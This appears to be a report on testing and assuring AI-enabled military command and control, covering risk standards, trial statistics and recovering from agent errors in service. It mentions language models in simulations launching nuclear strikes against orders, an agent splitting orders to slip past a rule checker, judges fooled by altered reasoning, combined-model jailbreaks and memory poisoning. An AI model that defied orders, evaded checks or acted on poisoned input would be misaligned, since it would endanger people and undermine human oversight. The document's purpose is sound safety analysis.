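Military testers often divide their measures into performance (whether the system does what its designers intended), effectiveness (whether it helps the mission) and suitability (whether a unit can operate and maintain it in the field). *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study for the US Air Force, concluded that command needs different measures from those AI researchers typically use. The task group's software, like the software in the time-zone example, could score well on performance and still fail its users.

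### Failure modes and effects analysis

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a system could fail, why, with what effect, and how anyone would notice. A fault tree, the method Cruz and colleagues used, works backward from an accident to its possible causes.

Traditional FMEA works well for parts that break, but an AI system can go wrong even when no individual part appears to have failed. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it.

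The adapted version lists 12 failure modes, including poor calibration, unsafe actions and loss of information between agents, and links each one to its typical causes, warning signs and controls. Unsound reasoning counts as a failure even if the answer is right, and a system succeeds when it recognises that it can't support an answer and refers the question to a person. Evidence affected by a change to the model, its data or its tools may no longer be valid.

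An entry for the task group might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Old position shown as current |
| Cause | Software records the time of receipt as the time of sighting |
| Effect | The helicopter watches an empty bay while the ships sail without it |
| Warning sign | Identical positions keep arriving after the aircraft has landed |
| Control | Every copy of a report keeps the original time of sighting |

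Pan and colleagues suggest controls for stale memories, such as letting old entries decay. That wouldn't have helped here, because the software treated the entry as new.

### When a catastrophic fault comes second

Many analysts finish an FMEA by scoring each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the highest-scoring failures first.

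The stale track could lead to the loss of a ship, so it might score 10 for severity. It occurs only after an unusual combination of events, so it scores 2 for occurrence, and it is hard to notice, so it scores 8 for detection. A second fault in the same system sometimes makes the staff's planning tool lose an hour's work. It scores 4 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 6 for detection.

Stale track: 10 × 2 × 8 = 160

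Lost work: 4 × 7 × 6 = 168

The team would therefore repair the planning tool first.

This happens because the scores are ranks and the formula treats them as quantities. If a 2 for occurrence means once in ten years and a 7 means once a week, a fault scored 7 is about 520 times as frequent as one scored 2, but the formula treats it as 3.5 times as frequent. Severity scores have the same problem, since losing a ship and its crew is far more than two and a half times as bad as losing an hour's work. These distortions don't reliably cancel out. A one-point change can also alter the order. If one analyst raises the stale track's detection score from 8 to 9, its total becomes 180 and it moves to the top.

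The simplest remedy is to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its severity, occurrence and detection scores. The 2019 joint handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the multiplication with a lookup table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. A team can also show the three scores separately, so a commander can see that a fault is rare but could sink a ship.

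Another option is to replace the ranks with estimates of actual frequency and harm. Pan and colleagues define risk roughly as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They also warn that in agentic systems most failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so an average can mislead. If 999 failures each cause an hour's delay and the thousandth causes the loss of a ship, a team that had recorded only the first 500 would probably put the average at one hour. The worst plausible case needs its own line in the report, even if nobody has seen it happen.

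### The American safety standard

The US military's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, doesn't multiply scores. The basic text is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). A September 2023 update added the reduction of civilian harm to safety reviews of future weapon systems, according to briefing slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the updated version as current.

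The standard sorts possible accidents, which it calls mishaps, into four severity classes according to harm to people, financial loss and environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital |
| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day |
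| Negligible | Injury that costs no working days |

Analysts combine severity with a probability level, from "frequent" down to "improbable", and use a matrix to rate the risk as high, serious, medium or low. Other slides from NDIA define "improbable" as a probability of less than one in a million and recommend using measured rates where they exist. There is also a level called "eliminated", which training and warnings cannot achieve.

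The standard covers accidental death, injury and damage, so an analyst can assign a severity to a late decision only by tracing it to a mishap. The stale track could lead to a missile hitting a ship, which an analyst would rate as catastrophic if enemy attacks count as mishaps. Cruz and colleagues did count them, but a stricter reader might not. If a false icon instead led the commander to keep the ships in port all week, the operation might fail without any accident to assess.

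Units also adapt the standard. AEDC, a U.S. Air Force test complex, labels both medium and low risks as low, so a risk it reports as low may be reported as medium by another unit.

Analysts rate how much control the software has and combine that rating with severity to get a criticality index from 1 to 5. A lower number means the software needs more checking. They rate control instead of probability of failure because they usually can't derive that probability from wear or past breakdowns, as they can for a pump.

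| Control category | Role of the software | Index for a catastrophic mishap |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nobody can intervene in time | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or displays information that requires immediate action | 1 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands or supplies critical information, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
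| Influential | Supplies safety-related information that an operator uses to decide | 3 |
| No safety impact | Has no control over hazards and supplies no safety-related information | 5 |

At index 1, analysts examine the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 3, they still run the tests but examine only the requirements and architecture.

AcqNotes' unofficial guide, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, notes that programmes must also assess hazards from AI and autonomy under this process. The standard may change to suit these hazards better. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that the Air Force would prepare a new edition, 882F, if the responsible council approved. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024)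 describes similar work at the US Army's aviation and missile safety office.

### Is software that only advises rated too low?

The task group's picture software controls no weapons, so an analyst could reasonably classify it as influential. With a catastrophic mishap, that gives an index of 3, which doesn't require anyone to read the code that confuses the two times. Someone would have to read that code if the analyst classified the software as semi-autonomous.

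The lower rating assumes that the operator is a real check on the software. Suppose the software produces ten dangerous stale tracks a year. An operator who catches nine of them largely controls the outcome, but if the operator catches only one, the software in effect decides the other nine, even though the manual describes it as advisory. Estimates of how many an operator would catch vary widely in the research on automation bias.

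The standard's wording gives some support for a higher rating. According to slides from NDIA, the "redundant fault tolerant" category includes software that supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions only if the system has several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. The task group had only one map and one helicopter. Without those safeguards, the software doesn't qualify for that category, and an analyst could argue that "semi-autonomous" fits better than "influential".

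Fault tree results depend on the operator in the same way. According to further slides from NDIA, analysts conservatively set the probability of a software error to 1 when they have no analysis to support a lower figure. If the only other safeguard is an officer who misses 30 percent of stale tracks, the tree gives a 30 percent chance that a stale track gets through. An analyst who assumes that the officer misses 1 percent gets a probability 30 times lower, even though the system has not improved.

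There are good reasons not to raise every rating. Safety engineers are scarce, most advisory software produces routine paperwork, and reading code reveals little about a trained model, whose faults may lie in its data. A sensible compromise would be to raise the rating when bad advice could kill someone, the operator has little time, and no independent source is available. The stale track meets all three conditions. Where the rating depends on people catching errors, planners could plant false tracks during an exercise and count how many the officers catch.

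### Nuclear command

Nuclear command is the hardest case for all of these methods. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its command systems includes nuclear command, control and communications. They expect AI's most important role in the strategy to be turning incoming data into an understanding of the situation. AI in that role wouldn't make launch decisions, so an analyst might rate it as merely influential.

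The severity scales are also too short. The standard's highest class begins with a single death, so a fatal workshop accident and a nuclear war fall in the same class. Both would also score 10 for severity in a risk priority number. If analysts judged an accidental nuclear launch to be improbable, the standard's matrix would rate it a medium risk, and AEDC's labels would make it low.

There are also too few events to estimate the probability by counting them. Suppose a country's nuclear forces have gone 60 years without an unintended launch. If the risk had been 5 percent every year, the chance of such a record would still be about 5 percent (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The record therefore barely rules out a yearly risk that almost everyone would find intolerable. Showing with the same confidence that the yearly risk is below one in a million would take about three million years without an unintended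 launch, and the system would have to stay the same throughout.

Near misses are more common than disasters and provide some evidence about the risk. In 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. In 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. Analysts can estimate how often such alarms occur and multiply that rate by the chance that every later check fails.

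The result depends heavily on whether the checks are independent. If there is one serious false alarm a year and three independent checks each miss one in 100, an alarm would get past all three about once in a million years. If two of the checks use the same AI model and always make the same mistakes, an alarm would get through about once in 10,000 years. Pan and colleagues cite research in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they advise against multiplying reliabilities unless there is evidence of independence.

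Physical evidence can sometimes replace a count of failures. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutron emissions to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable test can detect a harmful outcome from AI in advance. They also cite simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's orders, though simulations can't establish a failure rate for a real warning system.

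The usual way to improve reliability, which is to record failures, repair their causes and see whether the rate falls, doesn't work if the first failure is final. For nuclear command, it therefore makes more sense to set fixed limits than to rank a launch against frequent, minor faults. For example, a force could require that no single sensor, model or message can raise the alert level, and that the people who judge a warning have a source of information that the AI hasn't processed.

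Such limits can also delay a response. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and each extra check uses some of that time. A force that checks too slowly might fail to respond to a real attack, and an enemy who knows this may be less deterred. Designers therefore have to weigh the risk of starting a war over a false alarm against the risk of confirming a real attack too late, with almost no data on either.

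## How are failures found before a system is fielded?

Testers can provoke failures in most command systems, though not nuclear ones, before anyone's life depends on the result. Suppose an army buys an AI agent to plan routes for a division's supply convoys. The agent reads engineers' reports on roads and bridges, looks up where the trucks are and proposes a route for the supply officer to approve. Testers would traditionally examine it in three stages.

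In a component test, testers try each part alone. They might give the language model 500 old bridge reports and count how often it misreads "closed to tracked vehicles" as "closed". In an integration test, they connect the parts. They might find that the truck database uses metric tonnes and the bridge database uses short tons, so a truck can be 10 percent too heavy for a bridge and still pass. In an operational test, ordinary supply officers use the agent in a realistic exercise, while radio links fail and an opposing force interferes. Probably only this stage would show that officers on the night shift approve routes without opening the map.

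In the United States, component and integration tests are part of developmental testing, which checks a system against its contract. Operational testing then measures whether typical users can accomplish the mission with it. According to the National Academies' review of Air Force practice, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), these have been separate phases for aircraft, and a system that fails the operational phase goes back to development. Each stage relies on the one before it, so integration testers don't have to repeat the 500 bridge reports.

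A single successful demonstration is weak evidence that an AI system will work in other conditions. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, criticise the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technological maturity on these grounds. An AI system can reach level 7, a prototype shown in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. If the convoy agent reached level 7 after a demonstration in August, nobody would yet know how it handles icy roads.

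Testers who write an assurance case must state what their results are supposed to prove. For the convoy agent, the claim might be that it proposes an impassable route less than once in 1,000 requests, and the testers would have to explain why the roads, officers and software in the test were enough like those in the field. A critic can then point to a gap in the testing, for example that every test took place in dry weather. The official who decides whether to field the agent considers this case along with cost, schedule and how badly the division needs the agent.

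### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the testers run the agent *n* times and see no bad route. If the true chance of a bad route is *p* on every run and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, the testers need enough runs that an agent with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass by luck no more than 5 percent of the time:

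0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

Testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 runs. They can estimate the highest plausible failure rate by dividing three by the number of failure-free runs. After 300 such runs, that rate is about 1 in 100. An exercise with 30 failure-free runs can't rule out a failure rate of 9 percent.

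If one run fails, the testers need about 4,740 runs in total to claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. The testers should therefore decide beforehand what they will do after a failure. If they keep testing until the results meet the standard, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

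Doing 3,000 one-hour runs with a real supply staff would take 375 eight-hour days. A simulator might finish them overnight, but the testers would then have to show that the simulated roads and officers behave like real ones. The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If only 30 of the 3,000 runs took place in snow, the testers have just 30 runs of evidence about how the system performs in snow.

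### When 3,000 runs are worth 30

Repeated runs of an agent may not be independent. If the agent keeps its memory, a misunderstanding in run 12 can affect run 13. In the British cyber evaluations, later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Even if testers wipe the memory between runs, runs that start from the same model, map and scenario tend to unfold similarly.

Suppose the 3,000 runs are 100 repeats of each of 30 scenarios. If all the repeats of a scenario succeed or fail together, the testers have only 30 independent results, and the lowest failure rate they can rule out rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10. When the repeats are partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 100 repeats and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent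 to about 275 independent runs, enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly 1.1 percent.

Testers who have seen no failures can't estimate how strongly failures are correlated without a finer measure, such as how late each convoy arrives. Running 3,000 different scenarios once each would be better, but someone has to write them, and scenarios generated from one template may all miss the same failures.

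Wiping the agent's memory before each test run removes one source of dependence between runs, but the agent will keep its memory in the field, so the testers would have good statistics about a somewhat different system.

### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Independence is one of eight assumptions that Richard and colleagues found in established test methods. They screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from defence ministries, test agencies and advisory bodies, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice only if its description showed what testers examined, at what stage and by what criterion. They also held a dozen interviews with people who work in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. They then worked out which assumptions about the system under test each method relies on.

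The table sorts the assumptions into their four clusters, with the convoy agent as an illustration.

| Cluster | Assumption | How the convoy agent could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two reroutings look alike, but one leaves the artillery without shells |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which reports to read |
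| Specifiability | The set of connected systems is known before fielding | An ally's road database joins later |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Memory carries over between runs |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The memory grows while the version number stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | After several late deliveries, the agent favours speed over safety |
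| Composability | A part tested alone behaves much the same in the whole | A weather agent's summary omits the flood that the route agent needed to know about |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Forty routes arrive in ten minutes |

Richard and colleagues argue that the properties of agents, such as persistent memory and delegation, weaken all eight. They inferred this from public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and ran no tests. Formal documents leave out much of what experienced testers do informally, and a dozen interviewees chosen through personal contacts can supply only part of this. The list is a good guide to where an assurance argument could fail, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

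### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record contains too little evidence to support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control," and they propose ten narrower claims instead.

| Cluster | What an assurance case would claim |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | Users trust the agent only in a defined role and context |
| Specifiability | Evaluators can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even if its final answer looks acceptable |
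| Specifiability | Rules check high-consequence actions before the agent commits to them |
| Stability | Testers can separate a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation |
| Stability | They can trace the change to its source and judge whether it was warranted |
| Stability | Authorised corrections reach everything that relied on the wrong information, in time for the mission |
| Composability | Testers measure the whole team of agents and can explain departures from the members' own test results |
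| Composability | They can observe and describe what passes between agents |
| Composability | They can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread |
| Composability | They can detect new capabilities or goals that emerge in the team |

None of the ten covers supervisability. Testing it requires experiments with people, which the review left out, so there is still no dedicated test of whether humans can oversee these systems as promised. Richard and colleagues think the record could support four kinds of narrow claim once the methods mature, but many of the methods come from preprints and nobody has validated them in command and control.

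### Mission envelopes

One of the four is a claim about a mission envelope. For the convoy agent, the claim might be that it "advises on routes for up to 40 wheeled trucks in the division's own rear area, using four named databases, none more than six hours out of date". The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose developers declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car can drive itself.

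Testers can sample conditions from a declared envelope. If it has five factors, such as weather and time of day, with four settings each, there are 1,024 combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 tests can include every pair of settings at least once. This is very efficient if one or two conditions are enough to cause most failures, but nobody has validated that assumption for agents. The tests could easily miss a fault that occurs only when snow, darkness and an overloaded network are present together.

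The comparison with cars also has limits. An enemy can deliberately bomb bridges until the convoy agent is working outside its operating envelope, whereas bad weather takes a car outside its envelope only by chance. The staff then have to notice the problem and go back to planning routes by hand, probably when they have the least time to do it.

### Checking the whole run

Suppose the convoy agent relies on last week's bridge report to propose a route, and the bridge happens to still be open. A tester who grades only the answer would pass it. Checking the whole trajectory could catch the mistake with a rule such as "before proposing a bridge, read a report on it from the last six hours". Software can apply this rule to the agent's recorded actions, however the agent words its answer.

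Someone has to think of a rule before it can be used to check an agent's work. There may also be several good ways to plan a convoy, so an agent could fail a strict rule because it phoned the engineers instead of taking the required step. Experts can judge such cases, but reading thousands of long records is slow and expensive.

A language model can do the reading. Testers give it written criteria and the record of a run, and it returns a verdict. Judges of this kind that could gather their own evidence have come close to human reliability on software tasks, according to work that Richard and colleagues cite. Other results they cite are worse:

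- In the first expert-labelled benchmark for judging agents' trajectories, no judge did well on every type of task.
- Judges changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the criteria without changing the meaning.
- When researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but left its actions the same, the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90 percent.

An enemy who can influence the agent's text might therefore be able to influence its grade.

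An unreliable judge also increases the number of runs needed. If it misses 20 percent of bad routes, the testers need about 3,740 runs that it marks as clean, instead of 2,995, to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. This assumes they know the miss rate, which they can learn only by having experts label a large sample with plenty of bad runs. Richard and colleagues recommend using such judges to explore results and decide which runs people should read, rather than for certification.

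### Rules that block an action

Developers can also put a checker between the agent and its tools. When the agent tries to issue an order, the checker compares the order with fixed rules and blocks it if it violates any of them. A rule might, for example, forbid the agent from reassigning more than ten trucks without an officer's approval. Testers can examine the checker much more thoroughly than the agent because the checker is ordinary software with a limited job.

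The rule covers only what its author wrote down. An agent that needs 60 trucks could send six orders for ten, and each would pass. A rule on the daily total would stop this, but no set of rules can fully express a goal like "keep the brigade supplied". The checker also needs up-to-date data. If its database of closed bridges is out of date, it could approve a route over a bridge that no longer exists.

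### How much variation is normal?

To measure run-to-run variation, testers give the agent the same task many times with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory. Suppose it chooses the eastern road in 44 of 50 runs and the western road in six. If an updated version chooses the eastern road in 42 of 50 runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it does so in only 25, the update has almost certainly changed the agent's behaviour, and the testers need to find out why.

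Testers can look for the cause of a failure by replaying a run with the recorded replies from every database and changing one reply at a time. The replay shows how the agent reacts to those recordings, which may not match what a live network would have sent.

A stable average can also hide a serious change. Suppose 90 percent of routes are good both before and after the update, but the percentage of night routes that are good has dropped from 95 to 60 while the daytime percentage has risen. The testers would see this only if they had split the results by time of day.

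### Testing the team

Testers need to repeat much of this work on a team of agents as a whole. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models, although each complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination, so a headquarters shouldn't expect the same rate from its own system, but the experiment shows that testing models separately for safety can miss what they do together.

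Testers can also insert a false report about a bridge into one agent's output and track how far it spreads among the other agents. The 14 failure modes from the Berkeley study of agent teams could serve as a checklist of errors to insert, though it wouldn't include new kinds of failure.

### Who does the testing?

In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. The Air Force separated developmental from operational testing, which had worked well for aircraft, but an AI model needs retraining and retesting whenever conditions change. Engineers had added Maven to an intelligence system that was already fielded, outside the normal acquisition process. The review covered only the Air Force and predates the Pentagon's recent rush to adopt language models, so it is best read as a record of past practice.

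The Pentagon's first AI chief later suggested in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that qualified people in ordinary units could test updates during a war. In March 2026, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies asked companies for a common test system under the name "Mystic Depot" (ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*). According to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, the system should compare people alone, AI alone and both together, simulate failing networks and run automated attacks. That comparison would address a gap, but the request lists what the government wanted and isn't evidence that the government has such a system.

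The main independent test office has shrunk. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The office oversees the armed services' tests and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support, expecting to save more than $300 million a year. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons.

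Descriptions of the cut differ because they use different baselines. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported a previous staff of 94, which the new limit of 45 reduced by about half. Authorised civilian posts fell by about three quarters, from 126 to 30. The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173, but the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to almost six.

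The fullest independent assessment of the recent Defense Department changes is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by GAO, Congress's audit office. It found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle, some of it in unfamiliar fields. GAO warned that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Staff also lacked access for about two months to central test data that a contractor had managed.

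Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross had already called the cut "dangerous" in October 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025)). In an August 2026 letter published by Warren's office, lawmakers objected that the department had given no analysis to justify the cut and had removed the test office's annual reports from its website. A report to Congress on the cut's effects was overdue as of May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

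The lawmakers don't name a weapon that reached troops with a fault the larger office would have caught. This gives Hegseth's side only a little support, because a smaller office will also document fewer faults. Software that starts as a rapid prototype may not come under the office's review at all. In February 2026, only 15 of about 110 rapid prototyping and fielding efforts were on the office's list, and the auditors were concerned that the services might be using this route to avoid operational tests.

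The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps programmes apply its AI guidelines, is also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan remained unfinished in April (Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026)). KJZZ reports that in the auditors' survey of ten AI projects, officials on six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is mildly reassuring because it means those teams had looked for them.

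### Thirty days

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release. A new board can waive testing rules that aren't required by law. There is a good argument for hurrying, because security approval alone can take 12 to 18 months, and the model under review may be obsolete by then. Troops also face risks while they wait for a useful tool.

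Kane and Chaudhry accept this for security approval and propose provisional approvals with continuous monitoring. They also want a separate, independent test of whether a model does its job, and they don't think speed justifies relaxing that test. They write that the department currently relies on vendors' own benchmarks. Congress authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team, but the department missed the deadlines and had set up neither by August. In *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, critics at CSIS also consider the lack of proper evaluation the core problem of rapid adoption.

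Better organised testing could save some time. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers from the start and testing in repeated small steps, and the department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* proposes letting validated results from developmental tests count towards operational tests. This would work well for a bridge database but is riskier for an agent, whose behaviour may change once it is connected to other agents and a real staff.

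How much testing fits into 30 days depends on whether people take part. A simulator could probably complete the convoy agent's 3,000 runs at 100 a day. If each run took an hour and involved real supply officers, the army would need about 13 staffs working eight hours every day. The army could still meet the deadline by giving a new model limited work at first, such as summarising maintenance records, and testing it for longer before using it to plan operations. Kane and Chaudhry would keep a model out of targeting cells until tests against human analysts have shown that it is accurate.

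## How are failures detected and repaired in service?

Testing before fielding does not cover every situation a system will encounter, so a headquarters also has to notice failures during operations and undo their effects. Suppose a brigade uses an AI agent to keep its record of which roads are free of mines. At 09:00 engineers report clearing a road as far as an old mill. The agent records the whole road as clear, and the staff start planning movements along it. The staff discover the mistake at 09:45.

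### What each detection method misses

A drift monitor compares a system's current data with the data it handled in testing. It might track the share of images that contain snow, or the number of messages the software can't read. One common design keeps a running total. If two unreadable messages an hour are normal, the monitor can subtract three from each hour's count, add the result to the total (which never falls below zero) and raise an alarm when the total reaches five. Four unreadable messages an hour for five hours in a row would set it off, although a single hour at that rate would not.

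Simple monitors treat each reading as separate evidence, but Pan and colleagues point out that streaming data breaks this assumption. A drone circling one snowy field may send 5,000 nearly identical frames, which a simple monitor would mistake for a change across the whole battlefield. A monitor can also miss a change that matters. If the enemy starts carrying ammunition in civilian lorries, the images look the same as before, but the label "civilian" is no longer reliable. The engineers' message about the mill was ordinary, so a drift monitor would not have flagged it.

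Staff can also compare the system's stated confidence with outcomes. If it marks 40 entries as 90 percent certain, about 36 should turn out to be right. Finding 34 could easily be chance, while finding 28 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. But outcomes become known late and unevenly. A brigade learns quickly that a road marked "clear" was mined if a truck hits a mine, but it may never learn that a road marked "mined" was safe, because nobody drives on it. A single wrong entry would also hardly change the average.

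Staff can use test cases with known answers to check the agent without waiting for events in the field. They periodically give a copy of the agent an invented message and check what it records. If a fault affects 10 percent of messages, each test has a 10 percent chance of exposing it, and the staff need 29 tests for a 95 percent chance of finding it. At four tests an hour, that takes more than seven hours. The staff also have to keep the invented messages out of the live record, because exercise data in a live system caused the American false alarm of 1979.

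In the brigade, the mistake comes to light when an engineer officer compares the system's map with one she keeps independently and sees that they disagree beyond the mill. The disagreement doesn't show which map is wrong, so someone has to go and look. Such checks take time, so a staff can check only some entries and would do best to choose those where a mistake could kill someone.

Labels that separate observation from inference might have prevented the problem. "Engineers cleared the road to the mill, 09:00" is an observation, and "the whole road is clear" is an inference. An officer who saw the second entry marked as an inference might have phoned the engineers. But an agent that misreads a message will probably label its misreading as an observation. A safer design would have ordinary software, rather than the agent, apply the "observed" label, and only to the sender's exact words. Even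 then, someone can drop the label when copying the entry onto a briefing slide, and some observations are wrong.

Records of operator overrides show where officers disagree with a system, and a sudden cluster of rejections can reveal a fault before anyone knows its cause. Pan and colleagues stress that override counts mean little without a measure of exposure, such as hours of work or number of tool calls. Twelve rejections in 100 recommendations are more worrying than 20 in 1,000. Override records also miss every error that nobody noticed, so the brigade's record would show no problem between 09:00 and 09:45.

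### Containment and recall

At 09:45 the staff first have to contain the error. They radio any vehicles on the road to stop, block the agent from changing the record, and mark the road "unconfirmed" on every screen. Deleting the entry would be worse, because a road without a warning looks safe. They also save the logs, in case an enemy caused the error. They can do all this before they know what went wrong inside the agent. Until they find out, they use a fallback mode and plan routes from the engineer officer's map.

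Then they have to find everything that relied on the false entry. If the staff make 20 decisions an hour that draw on the road record, 45 minutes is three quarters of an hour:

20 × 0.75 = 15 decisions to re-examine.

It makes sense to sort the 15 by how soon they could do harm, not by when the staff made them. The numbers in the table are invented.

| State of the decision at 09:45 | Number | What the staff do |
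|---|---|---|
| Vehicles already on the road | 3 | Stop them and send engineers |
| Orders sent, but vehicles not yet on the road | 4 | Cancel or reroute |
| Plans not yet issued | 8 | Check before issuing |

The number of affected decisions could be lower or higher than 15. If the software recorded which entries each decision used, the staff might find that only six of the 15 involved this road. Otherwise, they have to open all 15, which would take one officer an hour and a half at six minutes each. If warning everyone who uses the agent's record takes another 15 minutes, they may make five more decisions before the warning reaches them. The brigade may also have passed the error to the division in a summary, and the division's staff have made decisions of their own.

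The US National Archives has said that federal agencies should keep records of their AI use and its results if they rely on them to make decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. A saved conversation helps an investigator months later, but for a recall at 09:45, staff also need a link from each source to every order that used it, in a form they can search within minutes.

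### Restoring, correcting and retesting

The staff can restore the agent's record from a copy saved at 08:55, before the error, and then re-enter the accurate reports that have arrived since. A copy saved at 09:30 would restore the error too. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the further back they have to go and the more reports they have to re-enter.

Changing "clear" to "clear to the mill" corrects only one entry. To fix the cause, the brigade could add a field to the engineers' report form for the point where clearance ends, and have the software reject any report that leaves it blank. Pan and colleagues count retraining, revised rules and tighter limits on an agent's actions as repairs. They place these repairs in a cycle called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system), in which staff record each failure and its fix, then check whether such failures become rarer.

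A repair can also break something else. Pan and colleagues therefore call for documenting any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. The brigade could replay the engineers' message, but the agent might pass because of a rule that fits only that message. Ordinary traffic is also a weak test. If the original fault affected one message in 200, an unrepaired agent would still handle 20 messages in a row correctly about 90 percent of the time. Testers would learn more from 20 varied messages about partly cleared roads, because the unrepaired agent would have failed on many of them.

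When the repaired agent returns to service, it can run alongside the paper map for a trial period in which no one acts on its output. The staff have to enter the decisions they made on paper, or the agent will resume with a gap in its record. Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should decide when to end the trial.

### When the agent remembers the mistake

Restarting the program or reinstalling it from a clean copy may not help, because the agent reloads its old memory. By 09:45 it may have used the false entry to conclude that ambulances can reach a village in 20 minutes and that the engineers are free for another job. Correcting the entry about the road leaves both conclusions in place. If the agent has passed these conclusions to a logistics agent, the logistics agent can send them back after the staff have cleaned the first agent's memory.

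Pan and colleagues treat an agent's lasting state as including not only facts but also its task lists, permissions, login credentials and the effects it has already had outside the system. They recommend recording four properties of each item: authority, provenance, recoverability and actionability. For the brigade, these could be who was entitled to write an entry, where it came from, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the agent may act on it. The staff could then search for everything derived from the 09:00 message. Without these records, the only safe course might be to discard the agent's entire memory of the morning.

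An enemy may have planted the false conclusion. Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers corrupted an agent's memory just by sending it queries, or poisoned the documents it retrieves. If the staff restore a clean memory but leave a poisoned document in the files, the agent can read that document again.

Recalling a false conclusion is even harder when a system learns in service by changing its own parameters, because the conclusion is spread through the model and staff cannot delete it as a single entry. Pan and colleagues would treat every self-update the system keeps as a numbered repair that needs new qualification. Staff could then return to the last good version, but they would lose anything useful the system had learned since.

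### Designing a fallback mode

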